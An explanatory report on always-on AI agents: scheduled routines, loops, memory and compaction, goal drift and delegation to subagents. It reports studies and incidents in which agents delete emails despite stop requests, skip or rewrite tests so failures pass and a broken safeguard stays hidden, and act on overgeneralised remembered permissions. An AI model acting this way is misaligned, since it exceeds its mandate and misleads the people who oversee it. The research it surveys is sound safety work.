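The limit on spending was the firmest. ChatGPT agent required the user's approval before a purchase in July 2025, and dots still did in December 2026, though OpenAI had loosened many other limits by then. Limits on contacting other people were less firm. Users had to supervise ChatGPT agent when it sent emails, but approval was optional in workspace agents. When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app in August 2026, users had to approve each text and its recipients unless they changed the default.

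Reversals were rare. The clearest case was Pulse, but three months later dots brought back its unrequested help and expanded it. OpenAI retired Atlas, its AI browser, in August 2026 but moved its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. Some releases added restraints. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI opened to all signed-in users in June 2026, turns off web browsing and agent mode for people worried about data theft. In September, GPT-6 Astra came with monitoring that can pause a conversation if an agent seems to have misread its instructions.

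Nearly all of these controls depend on someone choosing a setting or on an automated system detecting a problem. The pause on neglected scheduled tasks is the only measure in these release histories that can suspend an agent's authority because its user has gone silent. If the user stops paying attention for long enough, the agent may stop, and a person then has to restart it.

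## Scaffolding: how work starts and continues without a request

On 1 October 2026 the software company Earendil released two related tools for running agents. Pi works in a terminal on one person's machine, and if it crashes, that person looks at what happened and tells it to continue. *Pi Durable* (2026) introduces the other tool, an experimental package that survives crashes, keeps conversations going indefinitely and lets several people steer the same agent. The two tools share code but differ in the harness around the model.

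Most coding agents started out like Pi. The Typical Set's *Your agent framework is a chatbot* describes tools such as Claude Code and Codex as having one source of events (the user's keyboard), one agent, and one session that disappears on exit. In a business, events come from many places, such as Slack at 3 a.m. or GitHub while nobody is watching. Once software passes those events to the model, work can start without a request.

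Scaffolding is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) attributes the recent return of such agents largely to newer models, which are better at judging when to check in with the user and cost less to run on long jobs. In one test of long coding jobs, moving from Anthropic's Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78%, compared with 40% on ordinary work. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to credit them, but cost and judgement do matter more when nobody is watching the run.

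### Reactive, scheduled and continuous agents

A reactive agent runs the loop that Bolin describes in Codex. A user's message starts the run, the model's final message ends it, and the agent then does nothing until the next message.

A scheduled or event-driven agent is also idle most of the time, but more things can wake it. *Long-running agents*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists a web request, a person opening a dashboard, a call from another agent, an incoming email and a stored alarm. The platform wakes the agent, loads its saved state from a database and passes it the event. After about two idle minutes, the agent goes back to sleep. It keeps what it wrote to the database but loses anything held only in memory, such as running timers and unfinished requests.

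Sleeping agents cost almost nothing. Cloudflare estimates that if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need computing power at any moment. The low cost means that an owner won't get a large bill that would draw attention to a forgotten agent. According to Cloudflare, a scheduled task can do anything a user's message can, including sending emails and changing stored data.

Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) presents a continuous design built with MIT. The harness repeatedly prompts the model to choose its next thought, given its past thoughts. A thought can remain inner monologue or include a command, which the harness runs immediately. A person's message enters the same stream as an observation, and the agent decides whether and when to reply.

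Laude describes a Headlong agent as "never asleep", though its loop consists of separate runs, each of which ends by scheduling the next wake-up. Unlike a scheduled agent, it does not need a person to supply a timetable or a checklist, because it triggers its own runs and decides what to do in each one.

Laude's staff shared one such agent, Audel, for a few weeks. On its first day, it sent a colleague an unprompted audit of that person's eight stale branches, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. It also reviewed two people's unfinished code without being asked and found a hardcoded model name. These findings are useful, but Laude reports only anecdotes, not how often the unrequested work was worth reading.

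All of Audel's conversations feed one stream, so it often told people what it had discussed with others, even after the staff had asked it not to. Laude hasn't studied what happens when two people give Audel conflicting instructions. The agent can also read and modify its own scaffolding. Headlong's core is less than 10,000 lines of ordinary scripts, and Audel had been working on its own copy. Laude advises users to run Headlong in an isolated environment, cap its spending and keep sensitive secrets away from it.

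### One event through an always-on agent

Commercial always-on agents mostly follow the second design. Anthropic names five parts that surround the ordinary loop: an event inbox and timers, which determine when the agent starts; memory, which carries information between runs; permissions, which limit what the agent may do; and an outbox, which delivers its work to the user.

Without the inbox, every outside service would call the agent directly. Two events that arrived together could then start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. In Anthropic's simplest version, a small program called a handler writes each event to a persistent list, usually a database table. A second program, the worker, reads the list and starts the runs. The inbox tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates.

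Suppose the coding agent has written a fix and needs to run the project's full test suite, which takes twenty minutes. Cloudflare describes a very similar case. The agent starts the tests, gives the testing service an address to call when it finishes, saves the job number and goes to sleep. When the result arrives, the handler stores it and the worker wakes the agent, which uses the job number to match the result to the right bug.

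The model now has no trace of what it was doing. The harness can replay the whole conversation, which is simple but expensive. It can instead supply a short note that the agent saved before it slept, with instructions for what to do if the tests pass or fail. Or it can supply a written plan with the current step marked, which Cloudflare considers the most robust method for long work. The ordinary loop then resumes, and the model reads the test results, perhaps edits the fix, and reports.

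At the end of the run, the agent saves the outcome and may set a timer, for instance to check for a reviewer's comments the next day. In Cloudflare's sample code, the model turns a project goal into a plan, and each completed step schedules the next one with no delay. A person supplied the goal, but every later run gets its trigger and instructions from something the agent wrote.

When an agent finishes a run, the result still has to reach someone. *Cron Internals*, from the AI company Nous Research, describes how its Hermes agent uses an outbox for this. The run puts its finished message in a queue, and a separate process delivers it and records whether delivery succeeded. If that process stops partway through, the system marks the delivery "unknown" and never retries it. This avoids sending the same message twice, but the agent's owner may not learn the result of a finished job.

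### The nightly bug fix as a routine

A developer can have a bug fixed every night without building any of this. Anthropic's July 2026 documentation describes a Claude Code routine as a saved prompt, one or more repositories and a set of connectors, with at least one trigger attached.

The developer first writes the prompt, which Anthropic advises making self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. A good prompt might tell the agent to take the highest-ranked open bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix the fault and open a draft pull request. The prompt might also tell the agent to stop if it can't reproduce the bug and note that in the bug tracker. The developer then chooses the repository, which Claude Code copies afresh for each run, and a cloud environment, which sets the agent's network access. Next, the developer sets a schedule to trigger the runs, say 2 a.m. on weeknights.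 Finally, the developer adds connectors for the bug tracker and perhaps for Slack, where the agent can post a morning summary.

Each run opens a new session, including runs triggered by GitHub. At launch, Anthropic had described a single session that followed a pull request, but by July two updates to the same pull request started two independent sessions.

By November Anthropic had renamed routines "scheduled tasks", though the old name survives in parts of the product. Anthropic also specified that the agent treats the saved prompt as an assignment, but that the prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run", because it proves only that the user's account stored it in advance. Text that another program sends with a trigger has even less authority. The harness labels it as untrusted data, and the agent is supposed to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt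 says otherwise.

In July, runs had no approval prompts. The agent could use any access the developer had granted during setup without asking, even at 2 a.m., so one setup form replaced the dozens of separate decisions a developer would have made in a daytime session. By November, most runs started in auto mode, so a run can now stop and wait for a person to answer a prompt if an action matches a rule that requires asking or if auto mode's classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. For a nightly job, that probably means waiting until the next morning.

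The default for connectors gives the agent more access than the job needs. A new routine includes every service the developer has connected to Claude, unless the developer removes some, and the agent can both read and write to these services. Someone who connected email and a calendar months ago for a different purpose gives the bug-fixing agent access to both by leaving one tab of the form unchanged. This default was in place in July and still in place in November.

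Everything the agent does through those services appears under the developer's name, including code changes, pull requests and Slack messages, so colleagues may not realise that an agent wrote them. The agent also has the developer's permissions. For example, Anthropic warns that if the developer's account can bypass a GitHub rule restricting who may change a branch, the rule won't stop the agent either. A senior engineer's routine may therefore have more access than a junior engineer's with an identical prompt.

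The run list is little help in spotting trouble. In July, a green status meant that the session had started and ended without an infrastructure error, and Anthropic told users to open the transcript to see whether the task had succeeded. The November version sorts runs into succeeded, failed and cancelled, but "succeeded" still describes only how the session ended. If the agent loses its connection to the bug tracker, it might achieve nothing every night for a month while every run is marked "succeeded". A bad status might have prompted the developer to revoke or repair the routine, though it wouldn't have narrowed the agent's scope. How long the mandate lasts therefore depends partly on whether anybody reads the transcripts.

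Anthropic did limit where the agent could push code. In July the agent could push only to branches whose names began with "claude/", which kept it away from the main version of the program, unless the developer switched on unrestricted pushes for that repository. By November the agent still used such branches by default, but a sentence in the saved prompt could direct it elsewhere without a separate setting. Anthropic told users who wanted firm control to set rules on GitHub.

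The default environment also has a network allowlist. The agent can reach common sources of software packages, cloud services and development sites, and gets an error for anything else. Connectors bypass this list because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. So the allowlist can stop the agent from sending code to an unknown website, but not from sending a message through a connected email account.

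Anthropic caps how often a routine can run. The daily caps set at launch were still in place in July. By November, there were hourly limits that customers couldn't pay to exceed, and no schedule could run more than once an hour. If the developer's GitHub connection breaks, the routine skips its runs and turns off after 72 hours. The agent can still do a great deal within one run.

### Loops that postpone the end

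Each run of a routine still finishes, but other scaffolding changes what counts as finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until it meets a stop condition. The AI Corner, a newsletter, summarises Anthropic's four kinds of loop by what the user hands over: first checking the work, then the stop condition, then the trigger, and finally the prompt.

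Normally, Claude Code stops when the model doing the work judges that it is done. With the command /goal, the user sets a condition, and a second, smaller model judges after each turn whether the work meets it. If the second model judges that it doesn't, Claude Code starts another turn, using that model's reason as guidance. Anthropic describes /goal and auto mode as complementary because auto mode removes most prompts for individual actions, while /goal removes the need for a person to prompt each turn.

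The second model can't open files or run commands. It judges only from the transcript, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a passing test run. Anthropic also suggests stating what mustn't change. The agent in the Reddit complaint made failing tests "pass" by marking them to be skipped, and without such a constraint it might well have satisfied the condition.

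One of Anthropic's suggested goals is to work through a labelled backlog of issues until the queue is empty. This task has an end on a quiet project, but on a busy one people may report bugs as fast as the agent fixes them, which makes the task open-ended even though nobody has changed the instruction. Users can guard against this by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns".

The /loop command repeats a prompt at intervals. If the user leaves out the interval, Claude picks each delay, between a minute and an hour, based on what it has just observed. If the user also leaves out the prompt, Claude follows a default one supplied by Anthropic. It continues unfinished work, then deals with comments and failed checks on the current pull request. If nothing else is pending, it looks for bugs or simplifies code.

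That last instruction means the agent rarely runs out of things to do, since almost any program contains something to simplify. It resembles "keep this codebase healthy", applied to one branch at a time. Anthropic adds limits that a standing mandate needn't have. The agent isn't supposed to start new initiatives, and it may delete or push code only to continue work already authorised in the transcript. It can also end the loop once the task is complete. Every recurring loop expires after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten one can run. For work that should last longer, Anthropic points users to cloud routines.

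Some developers have made such loops their ordinary way of working. O'Reilly's *Loop engineering* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore". He says loops now do the prompting and work out what to do, and his job is to write them. Cherny is very far from a typical user, however. The essay suggests that this may be the future of coding, but it expresses scepticism and warns that costs can vary wildly.

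A standing agent can collect further jobs simply because it is already running. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced scheduled runs for companies that build on its models, quotes a founder named Sara Du, who says most users prefer a few agents to many. Schedules let them "bundle more capabilities into one autonomous agent", for example one that watches several sales and hiring processes, asks people for updates and pushes the next steps along. A testimonial on a seller's website can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that scope can grow because adding a duty to an existing agent is easier than setting up another. The combined agent then needs the access required for all its jobs.

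### What cron could already do

Unix systems have had cron, a program that starts other programs at set times, since the 1970s, and Claude Code's schedules use cron's notation. Queues and workers are just as familiar to programmers, so a sceptic could object that the scaffolding for always-on agents is old engineering under a new name.

This is correct as a description of the parts. It also helps readers avoid treating every timer as a step towards autonomy. Nightly backups have run without a request for decades, and a badly written script with an administrator's password can destroy a company's data even when no language model is involved.

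But a backup script contains its own steps. The person who installs it can read them, work out which folders it needs and give it access to those alone. In a situation its author didn't foresee, it usually stops with an error or repeats the same mistake every night, and either is fairly easy to trace. A routine's prompt describes the result the developer wants, and the model works out the steps during the run. Tonight's bug might be in the login page and tomorrow's in the billing code. Since nobody knows in advance what the agent will need, the developer has to grant access to whatever it could plausibly use.

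Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, makes the same distinction between traditional software, which automates predictable processes, and agents, which can pursue an outcome even when the path to it is unpredictable. Prakash's example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. An ordinary program could detect a shortage and send a standard order. The agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier, asks a manager to approve the price, places the order and follows it for weeks. Along the way, the supplier might ask a question, stop answering or raise the price after the order is placed. The reason to use an agent is that it can respond to such events, but this also means it faces decisions that the manager never saw.

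Prakash recommends durable execution, an older engineering technique in which the software records the result of each step that touches the outside world, so that after a crash it can resume without repeating completed steps. The record can't be used to check whether the agent chose the right supplier, and Prakash treats correctness as a separate problem.

The difference is one of degree, because a model can be one part of an otherwise fixed program. A developer who wants the nightly fix without letting the agent choose which bug to work on could have an ordinary script select the bug, check that it belongs to an approved part of the code, and pass only that bug to the agent. The model would still decide how to fix it.

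## Memory: what carries over from one run to the next

Each night the bug-fixing routine opens a new session, and the model's only information about earlier runs is any saved text that the harness puts into its prompt. Without that text, it has no record of which bugs it has already tried to fix or of the developer's request on Tuesday to leave the login page alone.

Some of the text carried over from earlier runs concerns what the agent may do. If the agent noted last month that the developer doesn't mind changes to a certain folder, it will read that note tonight alongside the developer's own instructions and may give both about the same weight. The agent's authority can grow this way without anybody changing a setting.

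### Kinds of carry-over

| Kind | Who writes it | Who can read it | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The harness, as the run proceeds | The model during the session, the user afterwards | When the user or the product deletes the session |
| Compressed summary | Usually the model doing the work | The model, for the rest of the session | When the next summary replaces it |
| Instruction files | Mostly people | Every session that loads them | When someone edits them |
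| Stored notes and preferences | The agent | Later sessions, and other agents that share the store | When the agent, a user or an administrator removes them |
| Reorganised notes ("dreaming") | A scheduled process that reviews old sessions | The same readers as the notes | When a later review rewrites them or someone deletes them |

When a session nears the limit of the context window, a harness such as Codex replaces the older messages with a summary. Engineers call this context compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that the summary omits no longer reaches the model in that session. The agent can sometimes recover it, but only by rereading a file that contains it.

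Instruction files, such as OpenClaw's standing orders, record what a person wants in every session, while notes record what the agent has learned while working. The difference between them can be small. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues note in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) that agents like OpenClaw keep their memory in plain text files that they read and edit directly.

Businesses can control notes more tightly. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes audit logs and notes kept as files, in stores that several agents can share under different access rights. According to the website i-SCOOP, a company might attach a read-only store of its standards to many sessions and keep a separate store for each user or team. Archiving a store makes it read-only and permanently keeps it out of new sessions. Deleting a store removes all its notes and their earlier versions.

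In May 2026 Anthropic released a preview of dreaming, a scheduled process that looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and memory stores and rewrites its notes. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. In its own tests, the legal software company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, partly because they remembered workarounds for awkward file types. Dreaming also picks up preferences that a team shares and passes lessons between agents. A shortcut that one developer tolerated could therefore reach an agent working for a colleague who never agreed to it, though Anthropic's announcement describes only the benefits.

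### Facts, preferences and permissions

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to repair outdated tests and change nothing outside the test folder. One repair requires a small edit to a shared settings file. The agent asks for permission, the developer looks at the edit and replies "go ahead", and the agent saves a note that edits outside the test folder are fine. A month later, during the nightly run, the agent traces the top bug to the payment settings, reads the note, and changes those settings without asking.

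The developer approved one edit to one file. The note mentions no file, date or reason, so a single permission has become a policy.

The agent might also have saved that afternoon that the settings file controls how long tests may run, or that the developer prefers short explanations. It could check the first by opening the file, and the developer would probably complain if it got the second wrong. But the agent can't tell from the code whether the developer meant to permit a whole class of edits. It would have to ask the developer, and it has saved a note instructing itself not to ask.

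Agents can also treat a user's remembered preferences as permissions. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents chose bad tool settings much more often once they had memories of a user. A note that someone is fast, concise or tolerant of risk may lead an agent to weaken validation, logging or approval steps, although the user never mentioned those steps.

### How one approval becomes a rule

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested almost this sequence of events in *The Memory Trap*. They gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent first asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes job, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account,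 where the agent should ask the user or run a check before acting.

Without notes, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of job. These jobs all involved code, but the notes had about as much effect on everyday tasks.

In the experiment, an agent overgeneralises if it writes a note that covers any situation the original conversation does not. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's words, by an average of two steps on a five-step scale. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

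An agent can also overgeneralise while reading. To test this, the researchers gave agents the raw transcript, which covers exactly what the conversation covered. Unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, so more careful notes would help but not solve the problem. How broad a note was judged to be also didn't reliably predict how much harm it did, so a person who only reads the notes may miss the dangerous ones.

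The researchers designed these jobs to expose the problem, used mostly one company's models and always loaded the note. The percentages therefore don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But the same models almost never skipped the check without a note, which strongly suggests that the note was the cause.

Agents can learn a bad policy even when nobody has given them permission. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents repair ten tests that were outdated and needed changing. The agents then encountered correct tests that failed because a safeguard was broken. In one case, the faulty code gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of 15 for agents without memory. They usually hid it by rewriting the test to expect the wrong answer, and a developer who checked the nightly results would have seen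 every test pass.

Real permissions also change, so notes about them must be updated. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, simulated changing permissions in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. One model read a history of grants, changes and stray remarks in instalments and updated a memory after each. A second model had only that memory to decide whether to carry out requests.

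In one history, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a routine database entry lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model treats the entry as a new permission, and the second orders the refreshments.

The chance of such a mistake is the chance that memory contains a false permission, multiplied by the chance that the agent acts on it. The agent acted on false permissions 99% of the time, so the risk depended almost entirely on how often memory contained one. In the worst condition, this happened for 45.4% of forbidden requests. When the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, the agent took the forbidden action in only 1 of 390 trials.

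Errors by models that wrote the memory in one go from the full history led to forbidden actions about 1% of the time, compared with 15% to 28% for models that kept updating an old memory. The histories were synthetic, but the same problem should arise elsewhere, because a model that sees only its previous notes can't tell which of them were wrong.

Cerruti and colleagues also fed the agent's own activity log back into its memory. The models created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 when the log had no content. This suggests that an entry recording the agent's edit to the payment settings could later be mistaken for permission to edit them. The effect on forbidden actions was small, at under three percentage points, but after three rounds the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out was 14 points lower than in the comparison group.

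### What summaries leave out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to delete. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's account of what happened. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out the instruction. The agent began deleting emails and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop. It deleted more than two hundred, according to Cerruti and colleagues.

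Compaction may not be the whole explanation. In an exchange on X reprinted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the agent's files had once contained instructions to "be proactive", and that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions. After compaction, it made them in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

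The same researchers placed limits of this kind at the start of long conversations and had various systems compress the conversations. On average, 17% of the limits survived. Losses were much smaller in short conversations.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction, which replaces their context with a summary. Seven models each received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request to break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Chen deliberately used short summaries, and longer ones preserved more rules.

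Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left intact. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user during the conversation, and by 45 points when it came from a memory entry. Agents also kept refusing most things that their training discourages, such as leaking secret keys. They mainly stopped following local rules, such as spending limits, which are the ones a principal uses to define a mandate.

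Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found smaller losses in real work. Across 44 coding sessions between people and agents, the next summary kept 81% of users' requirements. Wang and colleagues had mostly tested smaller models on limits surrounded by unrelated text, which probably explains much of the difference. In the coding sessions, summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

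A summary written to help the agent continue will keep the goal. The agent can also reread its code to see what it was building, but a restriction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth summary about two were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex.

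Compaction hardly changed the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so a company that measured only finished work would see no problem. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the cheating started before the first compaction, and they did not find that the lost rules caused it.

### Goal drift

An agent can also gradually stop following its instructions while they are still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The instructions set one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then pressured the agent to pursue a different goal, such as profit.

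The drift score is the share of its budget an agent invested in suitable companies without this pressure, minus the share it invested in them under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. After 30 simulated quarters, agents told to seek profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Stating the goal more emphatically removed most of the drift.

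Agents found it harder to return to cutting emissions after pursuing profit for a while as a means to an end. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier work, though it sometimes failed to sell shares it already held.

Drift was mostly lower when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of equal length, so the length of the transcript didn't seem to be the main cause. They suspect that agents copy patterns in their own earlier behaviour, but call their evidence only suggestive.

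*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then gave them a transcript of GPT-4o mini drifting for 30 quarters and had them take over from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and in a harder version of the test only GPT-5.1 did.

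This resembles upgrading the model behind a standing agent while keeping the agent's history. However, some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions about selling old shares, and the effect varied in a second simulation, set in an emergency room. The study is good evidence that a model can pick up bad habits from a transcript, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

Notes can also carry a changed goal into later sessions. When a user in Liang and colleagues' experiments told the agent to "prioritize speed here", the judge model classed at least 77% of each tested model's notes as recording a standing goal. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the task at hand.

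Violations late in an agent's operation can have causes other than drift. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act for patients, the first permission violation by agents that completed their task came at a median of 42% of the way through. Agents often broke rules they had read. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company, and its violations increased over time. Violations by an agent with no memory also increased, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. When the researchers gave the same requests to agents with increasing amounts of accumulated memory, violations still tended to rise, which is much better evidence that memory contributed.

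### When memory narrows scope

Without memory, the developer would have to tell the agent every night to leave the login page alone. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drew on users' real corrections to coding agents to test whether agents respected them in later tasks. With no record of the corrections, agents met 31.6% of the requirements. A full list of rules in the prompt raised this to 55.0%, and rules with a stated scope and a check during the work raised it to 70.1%.

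Their own system, TellOnce, works out whether a correction should last, where it applies and what exceptions it has. It doesn't store instructions meant for one task. In tests with simulated users on one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated every preference without memory and 39.2% of them with TellOnce, and it completed its tasks about as well in both cases. Under this design, the warning about the login page should become a rule, but the developer's "go ahead" never should.

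Memory therefore narrows an agent's scope when it preserves limits and lets one-off permissions lapse. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of limits by storing them separately and adding them back after each summary. In Chen's tests, putting the rules back reduced violations to zero. Applying a remembered limit too broadly also tends to do less harm than applying a remembered permission too broadly. The first leads an agent to ask an unnecessary question or leave a bug unfixed, while the second may lead it to change the payment settings.

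A limit that carries over from one run to the next may not restrain an agent if it leaves each decision to the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote standing rules for an agent mostly chose "ask". They then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests, so the rules didn't necessarily restrain the agent any more than before.

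People can at least inspect and correct saved notes. But outsiders can plant false memories, so a note doesn't prove that the user agreed to anything, and it needs a source that someone can check. Strict checking can also block legitimate work. When Cerruti and colleagues discarded permissions with any unauthorised source, forbidden actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%.

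Old permissions are a particular weakness. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent agents, found many ways to grant and check permission but almost none to revoke it during use or let it expire. A note that a developer said "go ahead" can stay in force after that developer leaves the company. A safer note would record the developer, the file and the date, and require the agent to ask again about any other file.

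## Chained delegation: agents that assign work to agents

An agent that starts a subagent writes it a message about the job, and the subagent usually knows little else about what the developer wants. Like a note saved for a later run, this message can leave out a limit on the job. Each subagent is also one more agent with access to the developer's files and accounts.

Developers often don't decide how many of these agents there will be. In Claude Code, the model chooses when to start subagents and how many to start, and Anthropic warns that "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents". According to Anthropic, Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and Claude Code instructs it not to use subagents unless asked. A company that builds its own agent without such an instruction may get a larger tree from the same request just by upgrading the model.

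### How an orchestrator splits a job

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a goal into parts, gives the parts to subagents and combines the results. Suppose the coding agent that maintains a codebase finds that a dozen tests have started to fail. Reading all the related files could fill its context window, so it calls a tool to start several subagents and gives each a written task, such as "find out why the login tests fail and report the cause".

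The harness gives each subagent a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent doesn't see the earlier conversation, the files its parent has read or the parent's saved memory. It runs the usual loop of tool calls and returns only its final message to the parent. The parent then reads a few short reports instead of hundreds of files, and might conclude that one faulty library caused every failure.

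Whether a rule reaches a subagent depends on where the developer wrote it. In Claude Code, most subagents load the project's instruction files in full, but the two used for searching and planning skip them. A rule that the developer typed into the conversation reaches an ordinary subagent only if the parent agent repeats it. A "fork" receives the rule automatically because it copies the whole conversation. An ordinary subagent has no tool for asking the user a question, so it must guess what an unclear instruction means or report back without finishing.

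Companies that build on Anthropic's models can give each subagent a different model, prompt and set of tools. In Anthropic's example, a lead agent investigates a fault while others search the release history, error logs, performance figures and support tickets. The agents share a file system, and developers can trace which agent did what. Netflix uses this arrangement to analyse logs from hundreds of software builds in parallel and pick out recurring problems.

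### Work, authority and responsibility

Assigning work to a subagent doesn't settle what authority it has or who is responsible for the result. If a parent agent tells a subagent to find out why the invoice tests fail, the assignment leaves open whether the subagent may also change the invoice code and who answers to the company's customers for a wrong invoice.

In Claude Code, subagents mostly inherit the authority of the agent that assigns them work. A subagent gets every tool available to subagents, including those for outside services, unless its definition lists fewer. If the main session is in auto mode, the subagent runs in auto mode too, even if the developer configured the subagent to ask before acting. Auto mode's classifier still checks the subagent's tool calls and reviews its final report.

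Authority can also pass from a subagent back to the main agent. When a subagent working in the background needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session under that subagent's name. If the developer grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant also applies to the main agent. In Anthropic's design, however, a message from another agent never counts as the user's approval and can't change a subagent's permission settings.

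No setting transfers responsibility. Ferreira notes that whoever assigned a subtask may not be the principal, and argues that answerability traces back through the mandate to the principal. Someone other than the assigner or the principal may have the power to stop an agent. For example, if a vendor runs an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority, but only the vendor may be able to shut it down.

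### The Intelligent AI Delegation framework

In February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind proposed rules for delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They define delegation as a sequence of decisions that transfers authority and responsibility as well as tasks. Their framework covers both people and AI agents, whether they delegate the work or receive it.

Under "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a piece of work only if someone can check the result precisely. If a piece is too subjective or expensive to check, the agent splits it further until an available test can check each part. The task specification must also set the receiving agent's role, its resource limits, how often it reports and what evidence of competence it must provide.

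Under the rule of privilege attenuation, an agent passes on only the permissions a subtask needs. For high-stakes work, those permissions expire when the task ends and may require a person's approval. If a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the system cancels the affected credentials along the whole delegation chain.

Monitoring is harder in a chain of delegation. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no way to watch C. In the scheme described by Tomašev and colleagues, B checks C's work, signs a report on it and sends the report to A. A then has to judge whether B is a competent checker, perhaps with the help of an outside certifier.

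Liability follows the same links. A holds B liable for a failure that began with C, and B can seek compensation from C. Since no user can audit a long chain, the framework adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. An agent can accept liability only if someone can pay for the damage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents post a financial bond, but a person or company still has to fund it.

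The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the rules would work together or how much overhead they would add. Its comparison with existing standards shows how much they lack. MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to limit a caller to read-only access. A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents, accepts a task as complete when the agent marks it complete. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) sums up ordinary practice as "send task, hope for the best", and points out that agents competing for work have a reason to exaggerate their quality.

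Contract-first decomposition suits "fix this failing test", since a computer can check the result. "Keep this codebase healthy" would not qualify until someone defined "healthy". Work can also pass a precise check without achieving what was intended, as when the agent skipped the failing tests. Checking also takes time and money. The framework exempts small, low-risk tasks, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury.

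### Thirty-one agents and one person

Suppose the coding agent starts five subagents and each of them starts five more. There are now 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. If each needs approval for 20 actions, the developer faces 31 × 20 = 620 permission prompts. At 30 seconds each, answering them would take more than five hours. If each of the 25 newest agents also started five, there would be 156 agents and 3,120 prompts.

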